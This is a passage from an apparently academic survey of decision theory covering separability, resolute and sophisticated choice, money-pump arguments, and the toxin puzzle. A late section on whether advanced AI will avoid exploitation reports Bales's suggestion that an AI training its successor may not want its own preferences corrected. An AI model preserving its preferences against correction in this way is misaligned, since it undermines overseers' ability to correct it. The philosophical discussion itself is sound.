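The agent can abandon reduction outright by working backwards and replacing each later choice with its score. After a white ball the gamble scores 1.65, so before the draw the agent sees a 0.89 chance of 1 and a 0.11 chance of 1.65. It scores this prospect at 1 + 0.11² × 0.65, or about 1.008, which beats the sure million. The agent never reverses its plan, but it would score the same final probabilities at 0.9901 if a single draw settled everything. This agent can judge the whole tree by a different formula from the one it uses within each stage. Sarin and Wakker (1998) found that if the same family of formulas must apply throughout, a rank-dependent agent can depart from expected utility in at most one stage.

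Hill (2019), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, argues that a test of dynamic consistency should use the contingencies the agent actually envisages and plans for. He argues that under such a test, dynamic consistency does not conflict with ambiguity aversion, the dislike of unknown probabilities.

Wakker shows that an agent without separability has to keep track of more than the prizes it missed. In his example, an agent with typical human attitudes to risk tosses a coin. After heads, it can take 40 dollars or an even chance of 100 dollars. After tails, it has the same two options. Its best plan is to take the 40 dollars either way, because no other plan guarantees a payment. But if it were bound to gamble after tails, it would prefer to gamble after heads as well. Its ranking after heads depends on what it would have chosen after tails, so it can't solve the two problems separately.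 Machina suggested that an agent could ignore unrealised events from long ago if their influence had faded.

Abandoning separability sometimes makes less difference than this implies. If the chance of a white ball is w, the plan to gamble scores (1 − w/11)² + (10w/11)², which is above 1 only if w is more than about 0.22. As w shrinks, the score lost from possibly getting nothing falls in proportion to w, while the score gained from possibly getting five million falls in proportion to w². On a very unlikely branch, the resolute agent acts almost like an expected-utility maximiser for whom five million is worth no more than one million. Wakker discusses a general result by Kim Border and Uzi Segal that if an agent's ranking varies smoothly with the probabilities and its choices elsewhere are fixed, its preferences on a branch approach expected utility as the branch becomes less likely. He also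 shows that the result can fail if the agent has equally good plans that differ elsewhere in the tree.

### The parent and the coin

Machina's best-known example concerns a mother with one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She would be equally happy for either child to have it, but she thinks it fairer to toss a coin than to choose. She announces that Abigail gets the treat on heads and Benjamin on tails. The coin lands heads. Benjamin points out that she preferred a toss to simply giving Abigail the treat, and asks her to toss again, but she refuses.

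Her preferences violate independence, because she ranks a mixture of two equally good outcomes above either one. Her refusal to toss again violates separability, because she would toss the coin if she faced the same options without an earlier toss. If she obeyed separability, she would toss again after every result and neither child would ever get the treat. Machina concludes that a risk someone has already borne can still affect what they should do next. An agent that didn't evaluate the branches separately before the toss has no reason to start doing so afterwards.

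Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, argue that the mother refuses to toss again because a second toss would make the children's chances unequal. If she tosses again only after heads, Benjamin has a three-quarters chance overall and Abigail has a quarter. The first toss gave each child an equal chance, and she keeps their chances equal only by acting on the result.

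The example shows that violating separability can be sensible, but it is weaker evidence about risk. Wakker objects that the mother's commitment comes from concern for equity and from her dealings with her children, and that we can learn nothing from it about her attitude to risk. The agent at the urn has made no promise to anyone. Bradley and Stefánsson also don't defend keeping to plans in every case. They think an agent that prefers known chances to unknown ones should respond when it learns something that makes a known chance unknown, and they would give up reduction in such cases.

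### Sequential consistency

In reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that any goal can be thought of as maximising an expected sum of rewards. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) prove that rewards attached to single steps can represent a goal if and only if the goal satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth, temporal γ-indifference. Under this fifth axiom, adding the same step in front of two prospects multiplies the difference in value between them by that step's discount factor.

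The result also depends on assumptions about what a goal is, which *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) separates from the axioms. One assumption is that the agent ranks policies by the distributions over histories they produce. The theorem therefore doesn't cover goals that depend on what the agent would do in states it never reaches.

In an appendix, Bowling and colleagues propose a further axiom, sequential consistency, which is unrelated to Sarin and Wakker's requirement about families of formulas. It applies to a prospect C in which some history h has a chance of occurring, and everything that follows h is replaced with either A or B. The agent must prefer C with A to C with B exactly when it would prefer A to B if h were certain. The idea is that the best way to pursue a goal after h shouldn't depend on other histories that didn't occur. Bowling and colleagues accept that someone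 might reject independence, but find it "much more difficult to reject Sequential Consistency".

Sequential consistency is independence for prospects that share an opening history, so the two axioms are closer than this contrast suggests. C with A in it is a mixture that gives h followed by A with the probability of h, and otherwise gives whatever C contained elsewhere. The agent at the urn breaks both axioms at the same point, with "white ball" as h, so anyone who thinks its plan reasonable has already rejected sequential consistency. The axiom is attractive because of separability, which Machina disputes. Breaking the axiom doesn't make a policy-level agent reverse its plans, because such an agent never acts on the ranking it would have had if h were certain from the start.

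Goals with constraints on averages or probabilities break the axiom too. Suppose an agent maximises expected utility but is allowed at most a 1% chance of ending up with nothing. Before the draw, the plan to gamble scores 1.09 and just meets the limit, so the agent adopts it. After a white ball is drawn, the gamble has a 9% chance of yielding nothing. If the agent applied the limit again at that point, it would have to take the million.

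### Redescribing the outcomes

Defenders of expected utility can reply that these agents seem to violate independence only because their outcomes are described too coarsely. According to the summary Grilo published, consequences must include anything that ought to affect a decision, such as regret and the decision process itself. "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" is then a different outcome from "Abigail gets the treat because her mother chose her". If the mother values the first more, she can toss once and keep to the result while maximising expected utility.

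The same move works at the urn, but it takes more work. Let the utility of getting nothing after giving up a certain million be −d instead of 0. The plan to gamble then scores 1.09 − 0.01d before the draw, and the gamble scores (20 − d)/11 after a white ball. If d is more than 9, both are below the sure million's score of 1, so the agent plans to take the million and still takes it after a white ball. But if the orange balls carry no prize, the original agent gambles. A sure million is available after a white ball in both trees, so to reproduce that choice too, the penalty d must apply only if the million was certain before the draw. The description of "nothing" must therefore include what the orange balls would have paid.

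Separability now holds, but only because the description of the outcome includes the information that a resolute chooser would have taken from the rest of the tree. Bradley and Stefánsson make a similar point about fairness, that redescribing the outcomes satisfies the premise formally but perhaps not the philosophical view behind it.

If an observer can redescribe outcomes to include any feature of the tree, they can describe any pattern of choice as maximising some expected utility, and the theory forbids nothing. The philosopher John Broome proposed that two outcomes should count as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. This gives the theory content again, but the content depends on a judgement about which differences it is rational to care about. People who disagree about whether it is rational to care about an unrealised prize will disagree about whether to include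 it in the outcome, and Hammond's theorem can't settle their dispute.

Redescribing outcomes also weakens the proof, because deriving independence requires a tree for every combination of prospects. An outcome such as "nothing, after giving up a certain million" can't occur in a tree that never offered a certain million, so the more of the tree an outcome's description includes, the fewer trees the proof can use.

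An artificial agent can record what happened more easily than what might have happened. Bowling and colleagues point out that if rewards can depend on the whole history, the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are enough for rewards to represent the agent's preferences, because the reward for each step can be the change in utility it brings. The agent's history at the urn includes the white ball but not whether an orange ball would have won a prize, so no single reward function over such histories can make the agent take the million when the orange balls carry a prize and gamble when they don't.

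### Regret and unfinished trees

Hammond now builds the argument on regret. In a 2022 paper, he calls choices between pairs of prospects "prerational" if some rule for behaviour avoids predictably regrettable consequences in every finite decision tree. He proves that choices are prerational only if they satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and the sure-thing principle. He takes the idea of regret from Savage, who had made Allais's choices and then decided they were a mistake. Savage compared them to adding a $93.85 radio when buying a $2,134.56 car because the difference looks small, although the buyer would never pay that much for a radio if he already owned the car.

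The comparison assumes that the decision about the radio should be the same with or without the car purchase, which is a form of separability. Hammond's formal argument makes the same assumption, because his rule for behaviour takes only the remaining tree as input. This assumption excludes resolute choosers before regret enters the argument.

In his 2026 paper, Hammond considers agents that can't model the whole decision tree. A chess program, for example, cuts its analysis short and estimates the value of the positions it reaches. Other trees grow in ways nobody could have modelled in advance. Hammond argues that a form of expected-utility maximisation still applies if the agent attaches estimated values to the points where it cuts the tree off. After each move, the agent keeps the part of the tree that is still relevant, adds what it can now foresee, and chooses again. It may then depart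 from its earlier plan because its model has improved, even if its preferences satisfy every axiom.

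## Can an agent that overturns its plans be exploited, and does keeping to a policy prevent it?

Hammond's theorem shows which premises an agent can give up when it breaks independence, but it doesn't show that the agent loses anything by doing so. Money-pump arguments are meant to show a loss. A money pump is a series of offers that an agent accepts one by one and that leaves it worse off than if it had refused them all, whatever happens.

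*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) begins with an academic in 1955 who has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. The academic would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because the pay is much better. But they prefer being an associate professor at $5,500 to being an assistant professor, and being a full professor to being an associate professor, because each step up in rank costs only $500. The dean charges $20 per swap of contracts, so after three swaps the academic has the original contract back and has lost $60.

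This pump works only on someone who doesn't look ahead. An academic who knows about all three swaps can predict that the second will lead to the third, which would leave them with their original contract, minus the fees. They therefore stop after the first swap. Gustafsson accepts a pump as convincing only if the agent knows every offer in advance, because losing money to a better-informed trader doesn't show that the agent's preferences are irrational. To exploit agents that look ahead, the trader asks for payment first, and the agent pays to avoid later offers that it knows it would accept.

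### Pumping the agent at the urn

A trader can use a money pump to exploit the sophisticated chooser's willingness to pay to have the gamble removed. Suppose the agent with r(p) = p² starts with a contract that pays one million dollars whatever colour it draws. Before the draw, the trader offers to leave the contract alone for a small fee. If the agent refuses and then draws a white ball, the trader will offer to exchange the million for the gamble, free of charge.

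A sophisticated chooser knows that it would accept that exchange, so it pays any fee below 0.0099 utility units, the difference between the sure million's score of 1 and the gambling plan's score of 0.9901. If it had refused both offers, it would have kept the million without paying, so it is worse off by the fee whether the ball is white or orange.

A naive chooser escapes this trap because it doesn't expect to take the gamble, so it sees no reason to pay. The trader can exploit it instead by giving it a contract that awards one million for an orange ball and the gamble for a white one. Before the draw, the trader offers to replace the gamble with a sure million for a fee of 0.005. The agent accepts, because 0.995 beats 0.9901, and it plans to keep the million. If it draws a white ball, the trader offers the gamble back for 0.5. The agent accepts again, because the gamble now scores 1.65,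 and 1.65 − 0.5 is more than 1. Compared with doing nothing, it loses 0.005 if the ball is orange and 0.505 if it is white.

| Chooser | Starts with the sure million | Starts with the gamble in its contract |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Refuses the fee, then gambles after a white ball | Pays to remove the gamble, then pays to get it back: a sure loss |
| Sophisticated | Pays to keep what it already had: a sure loss | Refuses to remove the gamble, because it would buy it back |
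| Resolute | Refuses both offers and keeps the million | Pays once to remove the gamble and keeps the million |

The resolute chooser pays 0.005 in the last case, but in return its contract no longer has any chance of paying nothing. An expected-utility maximiser pays no fees in either case, because it prefers the gamble both before and after the draw.

People disagree about whether the sophisticated chooser has been money-pumped. Ihor Kendiukhov argues that rational agents can reject independence. In 2026, he described sophisticated choosers as immune to money pumps because they never adopt a plan that they will later abandon. Elliott Thornley objected that, on the usual definition, an agent is money-pumped if it knows in advance what offers it will face and pays for something it could have kept for free. Kendiukhov then qualified his claim.

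A defender of the sophisticated chooser might still say that it couldn't have kept the million, because it would have taken the gamble later. Gustafsson agrees that paying the fee is reasonable for an agent with these preferences, but argues that the preferences are at fault. The only reason the agent can't rely on itself to refuse the gamble is that its preferences will reverse.

### What the pump assumes

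Gustafsson lists six premises for the pump against independence:

- If the agent prefers one prospect to another, it still prefers it after some small worsening, such as a fee. This excludes an agent that avoids every pump by never paying for anything.
- The agent's choice at a node depends only on what it can still reach, which is separability.
- The agent predicts its later choices and takes them into account, at least at nodes it can reach without having already chosen irrationally.
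- The series of offers is possible.
- A rational agent that knows the whole problem doesn't end up with a worsened version of what it would have had by walking away.
- If certain preferences would force an agent to choose irrationally in some possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation.

The resolute chooser avoids exploitation by rejecting separability, though Gustafsson argues that rejecting it is irrational. The last premise can also be disputed, because it lets one hypothetical series of offers count against an agent's preferences even if nobody will ever make those offers.

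The urn pump uses the agent's preferences both before the draw and after a white ball is drawn. Gustafsson has another pump that uses only the agent's preferences in Allais's two choices between plain lotteries. Suppose a fair coin flip determines which contract the agent will hold when it draws from the urn. After heads, the contract pays a million if the ball is white and nothing if it is orange. After tails, it gives the agent the gamble if the ball is white and a million if it is orange. Once the coin has landed, a trader offers a swap for a fee of 0.005.

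After heads, the agent swaps the million for the gamble, because this raises its score from 0.0121 to 0.02, or 0.015 after the fee. After tails, it swaps the gamble for the million, which raises its score from 0.9901 to 0.995 after the fee. Before the toss, the agent has a 5% chance of five million, a 50% chance of one million and a 45% chance of nothing, with or without the swaps, so the swaps only add fees. A sophisticated chooser would therefore pay 0.002 before the toss to stop the trader from making either offer, although it could refuse both for free.

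An agent that gives up reduction avoids both pumps. At the urn, it already ranks the plan to gamble above the sure million before the draw, so it refuses the fee and gambles. When the coin decides its contract, the agent sees a point in the swaps because it cares about how the chances are divided between stages as well as the final probabilities.

Gustafsson needs further premises when an agent violates independence by becoming indifferent between two options rather than by reversing its preference. For example, an agent that looks only at the worst outcome prefers five million to one million, but is indifferent between them if a coin toss might leave it with nothing either way. To turn this indifference into a reversal, Gustafsson makes the better prize slightly worse and assumes that this makes the whole prospect worse. The assumption fails for this agent, because its worst outcome is still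 nothing.

### Refusing free information

An agent that will overturn its plan also has a reason to avoid evidence. Suppose the agent at the urn must choose between two contracts. One pays a million whatever happens. The other pays a million if the ball is orange and gives the agent the gamble if it is white. The agent can choose now or first see the colour of the ball for free.

If the agent chooses now, it takes the certain million and scores 1. If it looks first and the ball is white, it will choose the gamble, so looking scores 0.9901. A sophisticated chooser therefore declines to look, and it would give up as much as 0.0099 of its score to prevent anyone from showing it the ball.

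I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that maximises expected utility, if four conditions hold. The agent must update its probabilities by Bayes' rule, learn which one of several mutually exclusive possibilities is true, keep all its options after learning it, and not change the payoffs by looking. In a 1988 paper, Wakker showed that an agent will sometimes prefer not to have free information if its preferences are complete, transitive and suitably continuous but violate independence, and it hasn't committed itself to a plan.

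Keeping to a policy removes the problem. An agent that looks can still make any choice it could have made without looking, by following a policy of making that choice whatever it sees. Looking therefore only adds to the policies available, so the score of the agent's best policy can't fall. A resolute agent at the urn is willing to look, and if it sees a white ball it still takes the million. This argument assumes that the agent cares only about prospects and that nobody treats it differently because it looked.

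### Why carrying out the best plan prevents a sure loss

The resolute chooser's immunity extends to every finite series of offers that it foresees, and it doesn't depend on the rank-dependent formula.

In a finite tree that the agent knows in full, a state specifies the result of every chance event, so each deterministic plan leads to exactly one outcome in each state. The urn example has three states: orange, white with a winning gamble, and white with a losing gamble. One plan statewise dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. A scoring rule respects statewise dominance if it always gives the dominating plan the higher score.

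Suppose the agent scores all its plans by such a rule and carries out a plan f with the highest score. No plan dominates f, because a plan that did would have a higher score. Refusing every offer is one of the plans in the tree, so the agent can't end up worse off in every state than if it had refused every offer.

At the urn, with a fee of 0.005, the agent that starts with the sure million has three plans.

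| Plan | Orange | White, gamble would win | White, gamble would lose | Score before the draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the fee | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Refuse both offers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Refuse the fee, then gamble | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.9901 |

Refusing both offers dominates paying the fee. The sophisticated chooser still pays because it has ruled out the plan to refuse both offers, which it predicts it wouldn't follow, and picks the better of the two remaining plans. The proof requires an agent to pick the highest-scoring plan and carry it out, and the naive chooser does only the first.

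Rank-dependent utility respects statewise dominance whenever its risk function always increases, as r(p) = p² does. The worst-case rule and CVaR don't, because improving an outcome that is already good may not raise a plan's score. But both give a higher score to a plan that does better in every state, and this weaker condition is enough to rule out a sure loss. An agent that applies either rule once, from the start, and keeps to the best plan therefore can't suffer a sure loss, although it may pick a plan that is worse than another in some states and better in none.

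The proof also covers agents that never have to resist a later preference. An expected-utility maximiser carries out its best plan because that plan stays best at every node. The same is true of the agent that gives up reduction and works backwards from scores, provided its stage-by-stage formula respects dominance.

### Where the guarantee stops

Keeping to a policy protects the agent only if it foresees the offers. Suppose a resolute agent starts with the gamble in its contract and knows only about the offer to remove it for 0.005. It pays, planning to keep the million. After a white ball, the trader unexpectedly offers the gamble back for 0.5. The agent's plan doesn't cover this offer. If it now applies its formula to the outcomes it can still reach, it accepts and loses both fees, as the naive chooser did.

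The agent can do better by adding the new offer to the original tree and ranking the plans again as of 8.55. Removing the gamble and then buying it back after a white ball scores about 0.970, compared with 0.995 for removing it and keeping the million, so the agent refuses the offer. This protection comes from an extra rule about which moment to judge surprises from. The proof shows only that the agent's plan was the best of those it knew about.

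An expected-utility maximiser needs less foresight. It can treat each offer as the last and accept only if its expected utility rises. By the law of iterated expectations, a gain at a later node is also a gain when measured from the start. After any finite number of such trades, its expected utility from the start can't be lower than if it had refused them all, so it can't be worse off in every state. This assumes that the offers give no information about the state. A trader who had seen the ball could still take the agent's money by offering only bets the agent will lose.

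The guarantee also fails if the starting point changes, because the proof applies only to a single ranking of a single tree. If the resolute agent loses its record of the 8.55 plan and ranks policies again after a white ball, the gamble scores 1.65 and the million scores 1, so it will pay up to 0.65 to get the gamble back. The agent can still pay both fees even though it ranks whole policies and carries out the best one each time.

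The tree must also be finite, because an infinite one may have no best plan. Gustafsson describes an endless series of trades in which each trade earns the agent money, but an agent that accepts them all must return everything and pay a penalty. Stopping after any given trade is always worse than stopping one trade later. This problem also affects expected-utility maximisers, and it resembles the case of the growing prize that an agent with a sliding horizon never collects.

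Even where the guarantee holds, avoiding a sure loss is a low standard. An agent that refuses every offer meets it, since it always gets exactly what refusing every offer would give it, but it would also turn down a gift of five million dollars. The agent in the proof would accept the gift, because accepting dominates refusing, but it could still have a very poor attitude to risk.

### Choosing a rule for choosing

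A single bad sequence of offers is also limited evidence against a rule. Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, argues that we don't usually abandon a tool because it performs badly in one situation, since it may make up for this in others. Deciding whether it does means weighing good results against bad ones, which itself takes a decision rule. Pettigrew has the agent use its own rule to judge whether to keep that rule, so as not to assume a rival one.

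A rule can pass this test even if it does poorly in one sequence. In the lecture *Choosing from a point of view*, Pettigrew (2025) considers two bets on a tennis match in which Paolini has an even chance of winning. Each bet costs £1 and pays £3, one if she wins and the other if she loses. Accepting both would earn £1 for certain. But an agent with r(p) = p³ scores each bet separately at −1 + 3/8 = −0.625, so it declines both. The agent misses a gain but pays nothing, so this is not a money pump.

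Now suppose the second bet is equally likely to be another bet on Paolini to win. Accepting everything could then lose £2, and the agent scores this policy at about −0.69. Declining everything scores 0, which the agent prefers to every other combination. By the agent's own standard, avoiding a possible £2 loss when both bets are on Paolini is worth missing a certain £1 in the other case.

Risk-sensitive rules do worse in other examples. Suppose an agent with r(p) = p² will be offered a bet that returns £10 if Paolini wins, at a price equally likely to be anything from £0 to £10. If the agent thinks she has an even chance, it will accept any price below £2.50. Before it learns the price, it can apply the same formula to this whole policy, which has a 12.5% chance of winning money and a 12.5% chance of losing some. The formula gives the chance of winning a weight of less than 2% and the chance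 of losing a weight of about 23%. The policy scores about −0.17 and never betting scores 0, so the agent prefers in advance never to bet.

The agent would therefore prefer to have someone who always refuses decide for it, even though it would accept a price of £2 if that were the only price it faced. Pettigrew reports that in this example, an agent with any risk function except r(p) = p would do better by its own standard to choose as if it had a different probability for a win, a different risk function, or both. This holds whatever probability the agent gives to a win.

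Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025), in *Choosing How to Choose*, find that risk-sensitive theories undermine themselves in this way for some kinds of uncertainty about which decisions lie ahead, while expected utility theory never does. Popular rules for agents with a set of probabilities don't straightforwardly undermine themselves either, but they often require the agent to pick as an expected-utility maximiser would, so that its choices in different problems fit together. The 2023 draft was more critical, describing nearly all such rules as self-undermining.

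According to the 2023 draft, a self-undermining rule can't be correct. If all its verdicts about what is rational were true, it would be true that using the rule is irrational. Passing the test doesn't show that a rule is good, because a rule that permits every option passes. The rule of choosing the option with the best worst outcome also passes in some cases, even though it too declines both tennis bets and so misses the certain pound. Pettigrew also raises the worry that every theory fails the test when an agent's acts can affect which state is actual.

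An agent with a policy-level goal can respond by choosing its betting policy before it learns the price. It then adopts the policy of never betting and carries it out. But if it had known from the start that the price would be £2, its best policy would have been to bet. The best policy under the formula therefore depends on how many possible decisions the tree includes. The agent avoids a sure loss with either tree, so its designer can't use the no-sure-loss result to choose between them.

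### Will advanced AI avoid exploitation?

Some AI researchers have used money pumps to predict how advanced AI will behave. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) examines an argument, inspired by Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, that advanced AI will act as if it maximises expected utility. One premise is that agents that violate the axioms of expected utility theory are open to exploitation, and that exploitation makes them less competent. The other is that advanced AI will be very competent, because developers put great effort into making it so, competition favours the most capable systems, and AI helps to improve later systems.

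Bales rejects this conclusion, partly because no money pump supports the continuity axiom. Hammond's agent, which always minimises its chance of a loss, would pay a penny to remove even a one-in-a-billion chance of it. The agent gets a lower risk in return, so it has not suffered a sure loss, though an observer may find the price excessive.

Bales also doubts that the benefits of immunity are large. An agent loses out only if someone actually runs the pump, and that person must know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them, and be able to supply the goods to trade. Such a person could often use other methods, such as fraud, threats or better knowledge of the market, and satisfying the axioms does not protect against those. Company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences like those of the academic in 1955, yet they survive in competitive markets.

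Immunity also has drawbacks. Effort spent on making preferences fit the axioms could go into teaching the system about financial markets, which might protect it better. Maximising expected utility exactly is computationally intractable when the agent describes the world in fine detail. And an AI that trains its own successor may not want to correct its preferences. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a successor without the cycle might pay to get A instead of C, which the original AI would consider a worse result. Bales concludes that the drawbacks of full immunity probably outweigh the benefits.

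The best reply to Bales is that developers and competitors can be expected to remove the weaknesses that actually lose money, even if they don't make AI systems fully immune to exploitation. An adversary who can inspect a system's code may also find weaknesses that no human trader would notice. Bales accepts much of this. The risk of exploitation probably does push AI towards behaving more like an expected-utility maximiser, most strongly in common situations where that risk is serious.

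Competitive pressure acts on losses, however, and maximising expected utility is only one way to avoid them. A risk-sensitive agent that keeps to its policy is just as safe from any finite series of offers that it foresees. When an offer is unexpected, an expected-utility maximiser can judge it by its future consequences alone, while a risk-sensitive agent also needs its original starting point and a record of what it has already traded. If a developer leaves out this information, competition will select against the agent's attitude to risk, even though the losses come from judging each new offer afresh.

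## Is it rational to follow a plan one would no longer choose?

A resolute agent avoids a sure loss by carrying out its best plan. At the urn, this means taking the million after a white ball, even though the gamble would score 1.65 if the agent applied its formula again at that point. Critics of resolute choice call this irrational. McClennen argues in its defence that an agent whose preferences shift over time does better if its earlier and later selves coordinate than if they treat each other as opponents.

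### Earlier and later selves

In *Resolute Choice in interaction*, Lotito models the selves as two players in a game. Player A moves first and third, and player B moves second. At each move, the player can stop the game or let it continue. Stopping gives outcome d at the first move, c at the second and b at the third. If neither player stops, the outcome is a. From best to worst, A ranks the outcomes b, a, d, c, and B ranks them a, d, c, b.

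If both players look ahead, they guard against each other. A would stop at the third move to get b. B likes b least, so B would stop at the second move, leaving them with c. A prefers d to c, so A stops immediately. They end up with d, although both prefer a. They can reach a only if A agrees not to take b at the third move and keeps to it. A sophisticated chooser is like the players who guard against each other, and McClennen's resolute chooser is like players who make an agreement and keep it.

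McClennen expects an agent to stick to its plan if failing to do so would leave both its earlier and its later self worse off. The urn alone doesn't meet this condition, because after a white ball the later self only loses by giving up the gamble. The condition holds once the trader charges a fee to leave the agent's contract alone. The resolute agent then keeps its contract without paying the fee that the sophisticated agent pays, so it does better both before the draw and after a white ball. McClennen's argument therefore works best when someone is exploiting the agent's shifting preferences, and otherwise gives the later self no reason to cooperate.

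Even when both selves can gain, they may disagree about how. If B ranked the outcomes a, c, b, d, the players would still stop at d. Both would prefer either a or b to d, but A would want b while B would want a. Lotito suggests extending resolute choice with a theory of bargaining to handle such cases.

McClennen also thought that the resolute plan should be a compromise between the selves. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz discusses a bookmaker who offers two bets now and may offer a third later. The earlier self likes the first two and strongly dislikes the third, while the later self likes the first and third and strongly dislikes the second. A compromise might be to accept only the first bet. An agent with a policy-level goal would accept the first two and refuse the third, because it judges every policy from its starting point. The earlier self's preferences therefore decide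 the whole plan, whereas McClennen would also give weight to the later self's.

### An ability or a preference

McClennen's account has two readings. On the first, resoluteness is an ability to commit. After a white ball, the agent still prefers the gamble but acts on its earlier decision. On the second, resoluteness is a preference that responds to context. The agent prefers the million after a white ball because it judges its options as parts of the whole decision tree.

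On both readings, the agent makes the same choice at the urn if it made a plan at 8.55. Suppose instead that it sleeps through the draw, wakes up with a white ball, and learns how the draw worked. An agent that has only the ability to commit has no commitment to keep, so it gambles. An agent with the context-sensitive preference takes the million even though it never planned to, which makes its choice updateless. A policy-level goal fits the second agent better, because it ranks policies the same way whether or not the agent worked out the ranking in advance.

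In 1997 McClennen considered three ways that adopting a plan might lead an agent to follow it: by changing the agent's preferences, by making it impossible to depart from the plan, or by giving the agent a second-order preference for steadfastness. He expected the right account to combine them, but wrote in a passage that Rabinowicz quotes, "I have not yet worked out an account that I find fully satisfactory."

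### The toxin puzzle

The philosopher Gregory Kavka published a puzzle in 1983 that tests both readings. A millionaire will give you a million dollars if you form the intention today to drink a toxin tomorrow. The toxin will make you ill for a day or two. The prize depends only on your intention, so tomorrow you will have no reason to drink the toxin.

In *Justifying Rational Choice*, Verbeek compares how the three kinds of chooser would do. The sophisticated chooser foresees that it won't drink, so it can't plan to. The naive chooser might plan to drink, but the millionaire knows it won't follow through. Only the resolute chooser can credibly plan to drink, so it gets the million.

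On the ability reading, the agent commits itself, collects the money and drinks. On the preference reading, the result depends on how the agent models the situation. If it treats the payment and the drinking as unconnected, the best policy is to take the money and not drink the toxin, and an agent with that policy doesn't intend to drink. If it takes into account that the millionaire pays only agents whose policy is to drink, its options are getting the million and falling ill, or neither, and it ranks drinking first. In the urn case, by contrast, the agent's policy works even if nobody predicts it.

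David Gauthier defended drinking the toxin by arguing that an agent should continue with a plan if this leaves it better off than it could have expected to be without adopting the plan. The plan to drink passes this test because a million dollars and a short illness are better than nothing. But the test doesn't support every useful intention. Suppose an agent threatens to do something that would hurt both itself and a rival, and the rival ignores the threat. Carrying out the threat would leave the agent worse off than if it had never made it, so by this test the agent should back down.

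In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson rejects a rationale of this kind. Once the money is in the bank, the alternative to drinking is having the million without the illness, rather than living without the million. The same problem arises in the urn case. Taking the million scores 1, more than the 0.9901 the agent could have expected before the draw without a plan. But after a white ball is drawn, the alternative is a gamble that scores 1.65. The test favours keeping to the plan only if the agent compares the result with its earlier prospects.

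The philosopher David Velleman raised a different objection, which is that the benefits of being resolute don't show that it is rational. In Stalin's Russia, a person might have been safer believing everything the Communist Party claimed, but that safety was no evidence that the claims were true. Gauthier had argued a few years earlier that belief and action differ, because people can sometimes see that a badly supported belief would benefit them, but they can't see, when they act, that an action would benefit them and still think it irrational because it is unlikely to succeed. Verbeek answers that truth is to belief what success is to action, so Gauthier should have asked whether people can knowingly reach more truths by ignoring the methods for finding truth. They can't do that either, so the parallel between belief and action holds. Verbeek concludes that success alone can't establish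 that a way of planning is rational.

### Six ways to be resolute

Gustafsson argues that resolute choice seems plausible only until its defenders explain how it works. The literature contains six accounts.

On the counter-preferential approach, the agent follows its plan even though it prefers not to. Gustafsson objects that an agent's preferences should already cover everything it cares about, so acting against them is irrational. The best reply comes from Thoma (2017), who argues in *Advice for the Steady* that we should judge choices by an agent's more basic desires, which its preferences can misrepresent. This explains how someone can be right to resist a temporary temptation. It helps less in the urn case, where the same formula produces both the agent's plan and its later preference, and neither obviously misrepresents what the agent wants.

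The revision approach avoids the conflict by changing the agent's preferences when it adopts the plan, so that after a white ball it prefers the million. Gustafsson replies that if an agent has to change its preferences to escape exploitation, this supports the claim that the original ones were irrational. He also argues that changing them is an extra option that should appear in the tree, and that it may have a cost. If it cost the agent at the urn 0.006, paying the trader's fee of 0.005 would be better. Rabinowicz denies that the tree needs this option, because a resolute agent makes a new decision at every step and could still depart from the plan. The tree would need it if adopting and following a plan were a single decision.

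On the constraint approach, adopting a plan makes the agent unable to depart from it. Gustafsson finds this implausible, because people who have made a plan can still break it, even if they never will. Removing later options is also an extra move, which may have drawbacks. Rabinowicz's weaker proposal, "wise choice", avoids the first problem. The agent considers only the plans that it expects it would carry out if it adopted them, so it needs to forecast its own behaviour accurately but doesn't have to lose any abilities.

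The second-order approach leaves the agent's ordinary preferences unchanged and adds a preference for steadfastness that overrides them. Gustafsson objects that steadfastness is just one more thing the agent cares about, so it belongs in the overall preferences to which the axioms apply. Defenders can accept this and include steadfastness in the descriptions of the outcomes.

On the fine-grained approach, an outcome includes whether the agent followed its plan, so an agent may prefer the gamble to the million but also prefer "the million, as planned" to "the gamble, against the plan". Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care whether one followed the plan, because the reasons for the plan may no longer hold and having made a plan is not in itself a reason to follow it. An agent might instead mind paying for something it could have kept for free, but by then the lost opportunity is a sunk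 cost. Gustafsson acknowledges that this objection restricts what an agent may rationally prefer, which purely formal decision theory does not do.

Verbeek describes an agent whose standard does take lost opportunities into account. The agent doesn't know how likely the three events are, and it minimises its largest possible regret, which is the gap between what it gets and the most it could have got in the same event.

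| Option | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Largest regret among all three options | Largest regret between A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5 | $2 | $10 | $8 | $8 |
| B | $10 | $5 | $1 | $9 | – |
| C | $0 | $10 | $4 | $10 | $6 |

The agent can take B immediately or go on to a choice between A and C. It plans to go on and take A. If it ignores B once B is gone, it switches to C, the option it originally ranked last. Verbeek argues that it should still take B into account, because regret is about what could have been. The agent then keeps to the plan by applying its own standard, without needing any special loyalty to past decisions. Gustafsson's objection to caring about sunk costs would apply to the standard itself.

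On the conservative approach, an agent follows its plan unless it prefers not to. This doesn't help in the urn case, where the agent prefers to gamble, but it can help an agent that finds some options incomparable. Suppose the agent swaps A for B, which it can't compare with A, and plans to keep B. It can then swap B for a slightly worse version of A, which it can't compare with B either. The conservative approach requires it to keep B, so it doesn't end up with a worse version of what it started with. Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in making the second swap. The agent had a reason not to plan for the worse version while it could still have A, but A is no longer available. A defender can reply that keeping B is also permissible, so an agent that always keeps B avoids the loss without acting irrationally.

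The six accounts suggest different designs for an artificial agent. The table is original analysis based on Gustafsson's definitions, not something Gustafsson proposes.

| Account | What it could amount to in a built agent | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
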